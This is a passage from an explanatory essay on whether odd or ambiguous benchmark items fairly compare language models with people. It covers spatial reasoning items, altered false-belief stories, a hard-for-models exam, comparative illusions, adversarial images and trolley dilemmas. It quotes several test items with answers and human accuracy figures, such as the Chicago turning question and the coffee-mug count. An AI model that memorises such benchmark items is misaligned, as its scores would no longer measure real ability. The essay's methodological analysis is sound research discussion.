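| An empty glass is on the table. Ali fills the sink. Is the glass wet or dry? | Dry | 79% |
| Ali tilts the right side of a seesaw down. Does the left side go up or down? | Up | 88% |
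| Ali is behind a statue and turns around. Is Ali behind it or in front of it? | Behind | 70% |
| Ali is facing away from Chicago and turns 180 degrees. Is Chicago in front or behind? | In front | 75% |
| A painting is to Ali's left. Ali turns left. Is the painting in front or behind? | In front | 67% |
| Chicago is north of Ali. Ali turns around. Is Chicago north or south of Ali? | North | 64% |
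| A box is east of Ali. Ali turns around. Is the box east or west of Ali? | East | 58% |

People can answer the question about Chicago without inventing a danger or guessing at a missing fact. A city stays in the same place when someone turns around, yet people got more than a third of similar problems wrong.

Changing a single word could make an easy problem hard. When soup was on the stove and Ali turned the stove on, people correctly said that the soup got warmer. When the soup was on the table instead, people often missed the correct answer, "colder". The kind of food mattered too. With coffee on the table, 79% of people chose "colder", but with stew, less than 1% did.

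Studdiford and Lupyan gave the same problems to 46 language models and found similar errors. The types of problem that were easy or hard for people were largely the same for Gemma-4-12B, a small Google model, with a correlation of .89. Gemma matched people best overall, although it solved only 61% of the problems. DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%) scored well above people but resembled them less, partly because they avoided common human mistakes.

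To check that people weren't just guessing or daydreaming, the researchers recruited a second group, whose size the paper gives as 70 in one place and 49 in another. Later in the session, these participants retried problems they had got wrong. Their accuracy on the first and second attempts had a correlation of .60, but this could simply reflect some people being better at the task than others. A regression that allows for differences between people and between problems gives stronger evidence: a wrong first answer multiplied the odds of a wrong second answer by 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 5.1). People may also have remembered their first answer and stuck to it, but random clicking wouldn't produce this result.

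An altered question that a model gets wrong may also be harder for people, even if the wording is clear. People's accuracy was 92% on problems where an action changes an object's state and 79% on similar problems where it doesn't. If a model fell from 95% to 75% on the same problems, a researcher who tested only the model might report a 20-point collapse. But people's accuracy also fell by 13 points, so the model's drop would be only seven points larger. The model's answers would still be wrong, but the human data would weaken the argument that its mistakes show it thinks differently from people.

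Some of these problems are arguably unclear. Studdiford and Lupyan grant that they have "some inherent ambiguity", which is why they ask for the more likely of two answers. In the stew problem, for example, a reader who assumes that the story mentions the stove for a reason may conclude that Ali is heating the stew, much as the schoolchildren assumed that the sheep and goats had something to do with the captain's age. That conclusion would be less tempting with coffee, which people rarely reheat on a stove. On this view, the 99% who chose "warmer" were answering a different question, and their agreement shows only that they interpreted the problem the same way. This explanation doesn't work for the Chicago problem.

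Participants in the second group also wrote a short justification after their second attempt. This is close to asking them to retell the scenario, and these justifications could show whether a participant pictured the stew on the stove or knew where it was and still expected it to warm up.

Studdiford and Lupyan go further and argue that people and models both make these errors because they match problems to familiar patterns. They examined the models' attention heads, components that pass information between words. Switching off the heads that responded most to irrelevant content, such as whether the object was a painting or a mountain, reduced the match with people more than switching off the heads that tracked the relation being tested. This is good evidence about how the models produce human-like answers, but the claim that people do it the same way is still an inference from the similar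 errors.

### Altered stories about false beliefs

Altered questions have been especially important in the argument over theory of mind. The classic test is a false-belief story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the participant has to say where Sally will look for it. Ying and colleagues point out that language models' training text probably included such stories and their answers. A model could therefore pass by recalling the answer, so researchers have good reason to change the details.

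In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman altered stories that GPT-3.5 had been getting right. One was about a bag full of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Ullman made the bag transparent, so the popcorn was visible, but the model still answered that the character would believe the bag held chocolate. Ullman tested only the model and relied on readers to agree that the right answer was obvious.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), by James Strachan and colleagues, reports that GPT models did badly on altered stories of this kind, as Ullman had found, but that the 757 human participants also failed on half of the alterations. A model's failure on those alterations doesn't show that it lacks an ability that people have, so the critics' argument still stands only for the other half.

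The human failures are ambiguous in the same way as the model's. A person who says that the character expects chocolate may have skimmed past the word "transparent", as people skim past "Moses" in the Moses illusion. Or they may have noticed it and failed to work out what it implies about the character's belief. Only the second is a failure of theory of mind. A follow-up question, such as whether someone outside the bag can see what is in it, would help to distinguish the two in both models and people. Hu, Sosa and Ullman's worry that tricky items test general reasoning also applies here, since the item requires reasoning about the properties of plastic as well as about beliefs.

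### Questions that are supposed to be easy for people

Some benchmarks consist entirely of questions that people are supposed to find easy and models hard. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, present 544 such questions, in text and pictures, grouped in families of four close variants. One asks how many coffee mugs in the forefront of a picture have no steam rising from them. (The answer is four.)

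Each family started from a seed question that had to pass two filters. First, at least one of five recent models had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. Then a review applied three yes/no checks: that the task is simple to explain, that people can easily solve it with common sense or perception, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. The last check also partly tests clarity, because a wrong answer to a vague question doesn't look absurd. But at this stage, a reviewer judged whether the question was easy for people without measuring how often people got it right.

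Judgments about which questions are easy or clear can be wrong. *Evaluation of medium-large Language Models at zero-shot closed book generative question answering* (2023), a modest forerunner of *Humanity's First Exam*, gave people the same questions as its models. People were expected to get about 90% right, but many struggled with word problems and abstract reasoning. They gave surprising answers to some questions that had looked trivial, but mostly gave the expected answers to some that had looked underspecified. People's wrong answers were often identical or very similar to the models' answers.

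Unexpected human errors can't change the correct answer to a question about counting mugs, but they do matter for the claim that the questions are elementary and for the reliability scores, which are the main point of the benchmark. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across a family of questions. A person who slips at random on 4% of easy questions would get four in a row right 85% of the time (0.96⁴). Kelly and colleagues also set out to compare the models' errors with human difficulty, and that comparison is needed before anyone can conclude that the models, at 85.8%, are less reliable than people.

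Selecting questions because models fail them also raises the share of flawed questions, since models tend to be marked wrong when a question is unclear or its answer key is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 candidate questions are unclear, and that models miss 60% of the unclear ones and 10% of the clear ones. A researcher who keeps only the missed questions will have 30 unclear questions and 95 clear ones, so the share of unclear questions rises from 5% to 24%.

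*HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, seems to have had a similar problem. In its pilot, many apparent failures of perception turned out to come from underspecified questions. Clarity therefore became the first of five checks on each item, and questions were edited until independent annotators agreed on what each one asked and what form the answer should take. Selecting for difficulty comes last, and the paper states that this step only keeps the benchmark challenging for models and does not affect whether people can solve it.

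The order of checking clarity and selecting hard questions makes a large difference. If a clarity check removed 40 of the 50 unclear questions in the example before any model saw them, six of the 101 questions that models miss would be unclear, or about 6%. A researcher can also check clarity after selecting the hard questions, which takes less work because fewer remain. But by then the researcher knows which questions the models missed, and may be tempted to judge the clarity of those questions leniently.

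### When people and models disagree about the same texts

A benchmark developer who can't run a clarity check might instead look at where people disagree with each other. Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagree with people mostly on the political texts that people also disagree about, and they suggest that ambiguity in the texts or the coding rules is often the cause. The pattern is real, but it is weaker evidence about the cause than it seems.

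They sorted the texts by whether two of the three human coders agreed, then compared each model with the third coder, and did this for each coder in turn. In the seven tasks where people were more consistent, the models matched the third coder on about 89% of the texts the other two agreed on and 66% of the texts they disagreed on. In the other seven tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%.

Some of that fall is unavoidable. Each text gets a yes or a no, so if 60% of careful readers would say yes to a text, no model can match a randomly chosen reader on it more than 60% of the time. Any annotator, however good, will agree less with a person on texts that divide people, whether the texts are ambiguous, difficult or boring.

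Comparing the models with each other avoids this problem, because 13 models need not disagree about the texts that split three PhD students. The researchers measured the models' disagreement as 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of models that say yes. This is 0 if the models are unanimous and 0.5 if they split evenly. In the more consistent tasks, it averaged 0.075 on texts where the three students were unanimous and 0.250 on texts where they split. One dissenting model out of 13 gives 0.14, and two give 0.26. The online workers also disagreed more about the texts that split the students.

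So something about the texts or the rules makes both people and models disagree among themselves, but it may be difficulty rather than ambiguity. If Studdiford and Lupyan had treated disagreement as a sign of ambiguity in their study, they would have discarded the question about Chicago, which is clear even though many people get it wrong. An annotator who gets such a question wrong has made a mistake, and so has a model, even if many people make the same one.

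The better evidence for ambiguity comes from the one task for which Nakamura and colleagues rewrote vague rules. When everyone classified the same texts again, agreement among the three people rose from about .27 to .64 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The three people were the researchers who had written the new rules, so they may have shared an understanding that the rules don't fully express. They had also seen the texts before. The models' results are better evidence because the models had only the written rules, and several reached .54 to .64 agreement with the people. So the vague rules probably caused much of the disagreement in this task. The original rules may have been vaguer than those in most real projects, because the researchers had reconstructed them from published articles with the help of GPT-5.5. But the researchers found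 the same patterns when they repeated their main comparisons with three detailed sets of original rules.

Nakamura and colleagues also warn that agreement can rise while the measurement gets worse, as it would if a rule told coders to answer "no" whenever a text is unclear. Two of the smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, agreed with people less after the rules were made clearer, perhaps because the new rules were also more complicated to follow. Unclear instructions are a much less plausible explanation for their remaining disagreement.

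## When are strange or ambiguous scenarios worth keeping?

Some odd or ambiguous items are worth keeping as they are, even though agreement rose when Nakamura and colleagues rewrote their vague rules. Ordinary items, or something close to them, have often appeared in a model's training text, while a scenario about elderly mosquitoes in elevators is less likely to have. Unusual items can also separate models that answer ordinary ones identically. In the study by Schröder and colleagues, all four models matched people almost perfectly on the original scenarios, and only the rewordings showed how differently the models responded to an edit.

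### Sentences built to divide models

Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) made strange items for this purpose in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*. They compared nine models, ranging from a table of word-pair frequencies to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A hundred native English speakers read pairs of eight-word sentences and chose the sentence in each pair that they would be more likely to come across. The researchers checked which sentence each model gave the higher probability.

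With random pairs of sentences from Reddit, the models mostly favoured the same sentence in each pair, and none predicted people's choices significantly better than the others. Even the table of word pairs predicted those choices quite well.

The researchers then looked for real sentences on which two models gave opposite answers. They also created new ones by swapping one word at a time in a real sentence, making it as improbable as they could for one model while keeping it at least as probable as the original for the other. "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" became "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", which GPT-2 rated much less probable than the original but ELECTRA, another model, did not. When they reversed the models' roles, the original sentence became "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling".

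Differences between the models were now easy to see. On pairs of altered sentences, GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA predicted people's choices significantly better than the other six models, and the weakest models did far worse than guessing. Every model except GPT-2 was significantly below the noise ceiling, which the researchers estimated by predicting each person's choices from the majority of the nine others who saw the same pairs. When they combined all the trials and took people's confidence into account, GPT-2 was below the ceiling too. For instance, it gave "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" a higher probability than "You can reach his stories on an instant", but all ten people who saw that pair chose the second sentence.

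One might expect people's answers to such sentences to be close to random, but they weren't.

| Type of pair | Pairs on which at least 9 of 10 people agreed |
|---|---|
| Two random real sentences | 52.2% |
| Two real sentences that divide the models | 36.6% |
| Two altered sentences | 60.0% |
| A real sentence and an altered version of it | 67.6% |

Random choices would produce that much agreement on only about 2% of pairs. People agreed more often about two altered sentences than about two ordinary ones, so strange wording doesn't necessarily make human judgments unstable. It helped that people were judging how likely each sentence was, because a sentence's oddness is relevant to that question. They couldn't judge how ethical it is to "behead a rattles", because the phrase doesn't describe an action they could recognize.

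Testing models only on items where they disagree is efficient. If two models give the same answer on 95 of 100 items, only the other five can show which model better matches people. But the resulting scores are easy to misread. When two models favour opposite sentences in a pair, every human choice matches exactly one of them, so their two scores always add up to 100%. A score far below 50% means that people agreed with a model less often than with its rivals on these pairs, but the model could still be right about most English sentences.

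Researchers could build moral scenarios in the same way, by collecting candidates that one model rates 3 and another rates −2 and then asking people to rate them. Since they would choose the scenarios before seeing any human ratings, they couldn't pick the ones that a favoured model gets right. They would still have to check the scenarios for clarity, because models may also disagree about vague ones.

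### Nonsense that people accept

"More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine at first, but it is incoherent, like the sentence about the rescued tree. The beginning sets up a comparison with a second number of people, and "than I have" doesn't provide one. Linguists call such sentences comparative illusions.

People nevertheless respond to them in a regular way. In an experiment by Zhang, Wang and Shain (2025), in *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference*, 494 Americans rated how natural sentences sounded, from 1 to 7. They rated "More students have been to Russia than I have" no differently from an acceptable sentence, "Many students have been to Russia more than I have". Changing the ending to "than we have" lowered the ratings slightly. The illusion was weaker with "than the teachers have", which scored 0.88 standard deviations below an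 acceptable sentence, and weaker still with "than the teacher has", at 2.74 below. (These are standard deviations of the underlying judgement that the statistical model assumes.)

The result for "than I have" is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the acceptable sentence is clumsy, and people rated it as less natural than the one used for the teachers. But the overall pattern is stable. The experiment repeated an earlier one, using about ten times as many participants, and the results were nearly the same apart from the small difference between "I" and "we".

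People can interpret a sentence differently even when its ratings are stable. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked 199 people to turn such sentences into natural ones with as few edits as possible. About 83% of the 5,970 edits produced one of a few sensible meanings. For every type of ending, at least half of the edits made the sentence about how often people had done something, as in "Students have been to Russia more than I have". The next most common type of edit made it about how many people had done it. A few participants added a negation, as in "but I haven't". The instructions may have steered people towards the two most common readings, because they included examples of "more" used in both ways.

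People also rated a sentence further below acceptable sentences when it needed more edits to make sense (*r* = .49), as noisy-channel comprehension predicts.

So the sentence about Russia is a good item for measuring how natural something sounds, but a bad one for asking whether the speaker has been to Russia. Someone who reads it as a comparison of frequencies would probably say yes, and someone who reads it as "but I haven't" would say no.

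A human-like model should accept these sentences as people do, while a model that reads literally should reject them. Early language models did neither reliably. In *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?*, Zhang, Gibson and Davis (2023) tested BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-3 by measuring how well each model predicted the whole sentence and how well it predicted a key word. They compared the illusions with sentences that people find unacceptable, such as "Many teenagers have installed Tiktok more than I have", which is odd because people usually install an app once. Only two of the eight combinations of model and measure favoured the illusion over the unacceptable sentence, as people do. The other six don't necessarily reflect careful reading, because two of them couldn't reliably tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones.

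*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes a test of a newer model, DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model tended to write substantially more about comparative illusions than about matched control sentences. This resembles people's slower reading of the illusions, but a long chain of reasoning might equally mean that the model had spotted the problem and was trying to solve it. One of the test sentences, "More girls graduated from high school last year than John did", has a singular noun after "than" and describes something people normally do once. Both features weaken the illusion in people.

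### Images that fool machines

Vision researchers have argued about strange items for longer. Computer programs can evolve abstract patterns that an image-recognition network labels "bagel" or "robin" with more than 99% confidence. Many researchers took these images as proof that networks see very differently from people, often without testing people.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people 48 such images and asked them to guess which of two labels a machine had given each one. People picked the machine's label over a random alternative 74% of the time. When all 48 labels were available, 88% of participants matched the machine more often than chance, and 90% did when simply asked "What is this?". The researchers concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly good guide to a machine's mistakes.

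Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) point out in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the 88% is the share of people who counted as agreeing with the network, not the share of answers that matched. Someone choosing at random among 48 labels for 48 images would match the network once on average, so two matches were enough to count as agreement. By this method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would appear to agree with the network. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched it on half of the images.

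They also ran new experiments with different wrong answers. For an image of a bright orange curve that the network called a volcano, the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, which can all contain a similar shape. The table compares the results. Its last column corrects for guessing with

$$k = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

where *a* is the average agreement with the network and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. If people either recognise the network's label or guess at random, *k* estimates how often they recognise it.

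| Labels offered | Agreement | Chance | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label and one random label | 74% | 50% | 48% |
| Network's first and second choices | 62% | 50% | 23% |
| All 48 labels | 10% | 2% | 8% |
| Network's label and three random labels (10 images) | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| Network's label and three similar-looking things (same 10 images) | 28.5% | 25% | 5% |

Agreement also depended on which image was used. For the same ten categories, people agreed with the network well above chance on the patterns that people had picked as most like the object, and below chance on those picked as least like it. Dujmović and colleagues also generated new images resembling television static, and people's agreement with the network on those was no better than chance.

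No set of answer options is neutral. Random wrong labels are often easy to rule out by colour alone, while the similar-looking ones make the task hard because the researchers chose them by eye to be tempting. The harder test still seems fairer, because the network chose from 1,000 labels, including the tempting ones, and was almost certain of its answer. The results of that test suggest that people mostly made educated guesses from colours and shapes.

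Zhou and Firestone reasonably reply that people can tell an image that resembles a bagel from one that appears to be a bagel, but the network had to pick a label either way. A participant who has to rate the rescued tree from −4 to +4 is in a similar position to the network. Zhou and Firestone's experiments also showed that researchers can't tell in advance which images people will be able to decipher. The debate has since turned to changes that are hard to see at all. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that these can affect people too.

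### Implausible dilemmas

Moral psychologists also have famous strange scenarios. Besides the lever version of the trolley problem, there is one in which a bystander can save the five people only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path.

In *Revisiting External Validity*, Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) worry that answers to trolley problems are weak evidence about ordinary moral judgement. When they surveyed undergraduates, 63% reported laughing at least a little at the footbridge version and 33% at the switch version. People also found trolley problems much less realistic than short scenarios about abortion or gay marriage. People with a strong moral conviction usually feel uncomfortable around those who don't share it, but for trolley problems, only the minority who found the dilemmas fairly realistic showed that pattern.

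Excluding sceptical participants doesn't fully solve the problem. Bauman and colleagues discuss two studies by Joshua Greene's team in which 5% and 12% of participants said they couldn't take a description seriously. The team excluded those people, but doubts about whether the action would work still affected the remaining participants' choices.

These doubts seem to push people towards following moral rules. In *When skeptical, stick with the norm* (2019), Körner, Joffe and Deutsch tested 417 people in two experiments, using plausible and implausible versions of dilemmas with the same possible actions and stated consequences. The implausible versions produced more deontological judgements, which follow a rule such as "do not kill" even when breaking it would save more lives.

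People who refuse to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others may be weighing harms against benefits but doubting the stated benefits. Suppose someone cares only about the number of lives saved and thinks that the push will certainly kill the man but will stop the trolley with probability *p*. The push saves 5*p* lives on average and kills one person, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is above 0.2. Someone who thinks that a human body has a one-in-ten chance of stopping a trolley will refuse to push, and the researcher will record a deontological judgement even though that person was only counting lives. A model that accepts the story as given would then differ from people because it has different beliefs about whether the push would work, even if its moral views were the same.

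The usual defence of such dilemmas is that artificial cases can isolate one factor. Physicists study falling objects in a vacuum, even though few things fall in one. Bauman and colleagues accept a version of this argument from the psychologist Douglas Mook, who held that an experiment can test a theory's predictions without resembling everyday life. They add that it must still engage the mental processes that the theory is about. *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best* (Plunkett and Greene, 2019) also defends the dilemmas, noting that people reliably disapprove of pushing the man off the footbridge. The footbridge and switch versions both trade one life for five, so comparing them should help to explain why people object to the push.

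This defence works if the two versions are equally believable, but they probably aren't. Diverting a trolley with a switch is routine, but students often scoff at the idea that a man's body could stop one. Some of the difference between the two verdicts could therefore come from disbelief. Körner and colleagues recommend only plausible dilemmas. That seems stricter than necessary, because two equally implausible versions could still isolate a factor, although the result might not apply to realistic cases.

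### Ambiguity as the thing to measure

Ambiguous items can be worth keeping because a researcher may want to know what people and models do when the right answer is unclear. Ying and colleagues advise designers to keep items that produce structured disagreement, and even to look for more of them. Their example is a photograph of a dress that some people see as blue and black and others as white and gold. The pooled answers look like uncertainty about the colour, but each person is quite sure. If designers drop every item with low agreement, they can't use the benchmark to test whether a model can cope with cases like this.

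They don't recommend keeping every item with a wide spread of answers, because the spread can come from an unclear question, as it may have in the irony task, or from an ambiguous situation. Both can occur in moral scenarios. "Helps a man in a wheelchair into a busy intersection" leaves open whether the man was in danger. "Shakes a crying baby doll until it breaks" is easy to picture, but one participant may rate the damage to a toy and another what the act suggests about Person X.

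They also suggest supplying or withholding particular information, which can help to tell these apart. A researcher could add that the traffic had stopped for the man in the wheelchair and see whether people's answers converge. For the doll, the researcher could leave the scenario unchanged and ask two questions, one about harm and one about character.

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), Scherrer, Shi and colleagues built a survey that kept ambiguous scenarios but removed incoherent ones. They wrote 100 moral dilemmas with no clearly better option, used a language model to expand them to 2,000, and then deleted duplicates and incoherent examples by hand, which left 680. They gave these to 28 models, along with 687 scenarios in which one option was clearly better. Most models chose the better option in the clear cases and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones, though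 some strongly favored one option even in ambiguous cases.

But a model can look uncertain just because it always picks the first option, since its answers will split evenly once the researcher has tried both orders. Scherrer and colleagues therefore asked each question in six forms and measured a model's consistency across the forms separately from its uncertainty within each one. Only models took the survey, so it can't show whether their uncertainty matches people's. To find out, a researcher would need to have people answer the 680 dilemmas and retell them to confirm that they understood them.

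### When an odd item earns its place

An odd item should have an answer to the researcher's question. People can judge how natural the sentence about Russia sounds without deciding what it means, but they would have to make up what happened before they could judge how ethical it is to rescue a tree from an injured kitten.

A strange scenario should also separate two models, or two explanations of one model's answers, better than an ordinary scenario would, because less can go wrong with an ordinary one. Looking for the key to someone else's briefcase meets this standard because the familiar words suggest a good deed even though the act itself doesn't.

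Strange items also need equally strange comparisons. The elderly mosquito item would be more informative next to "Person X held the elevator door so an elderly mosquito could get in". That sentence is just as strange and uses most of the same words, so strangeness alone couldn't explain a difference between the two ratings. If people preferred closing the door to holding it and a model had the opposite preference, it would be hard to attribute the disagreement to the wording.

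The images show why researchers should also vary the answer options. If a model's agreement with people on an odd scenario disappears once participants can choose "does not make sense", the agreement was partly due to the original options.

The rescued tree fails as a moral scenario, but it could be a good item in a test of reading. A researcher could ask people and models what was in danger, and offer "the tree", "the kitten" and "can't tell" as answers. The models' answers would be compared with the share of people who chose each option. Some people mentally repair the sentence, which is a problem in a moral test but would be part of what the researcher wants to measure here.
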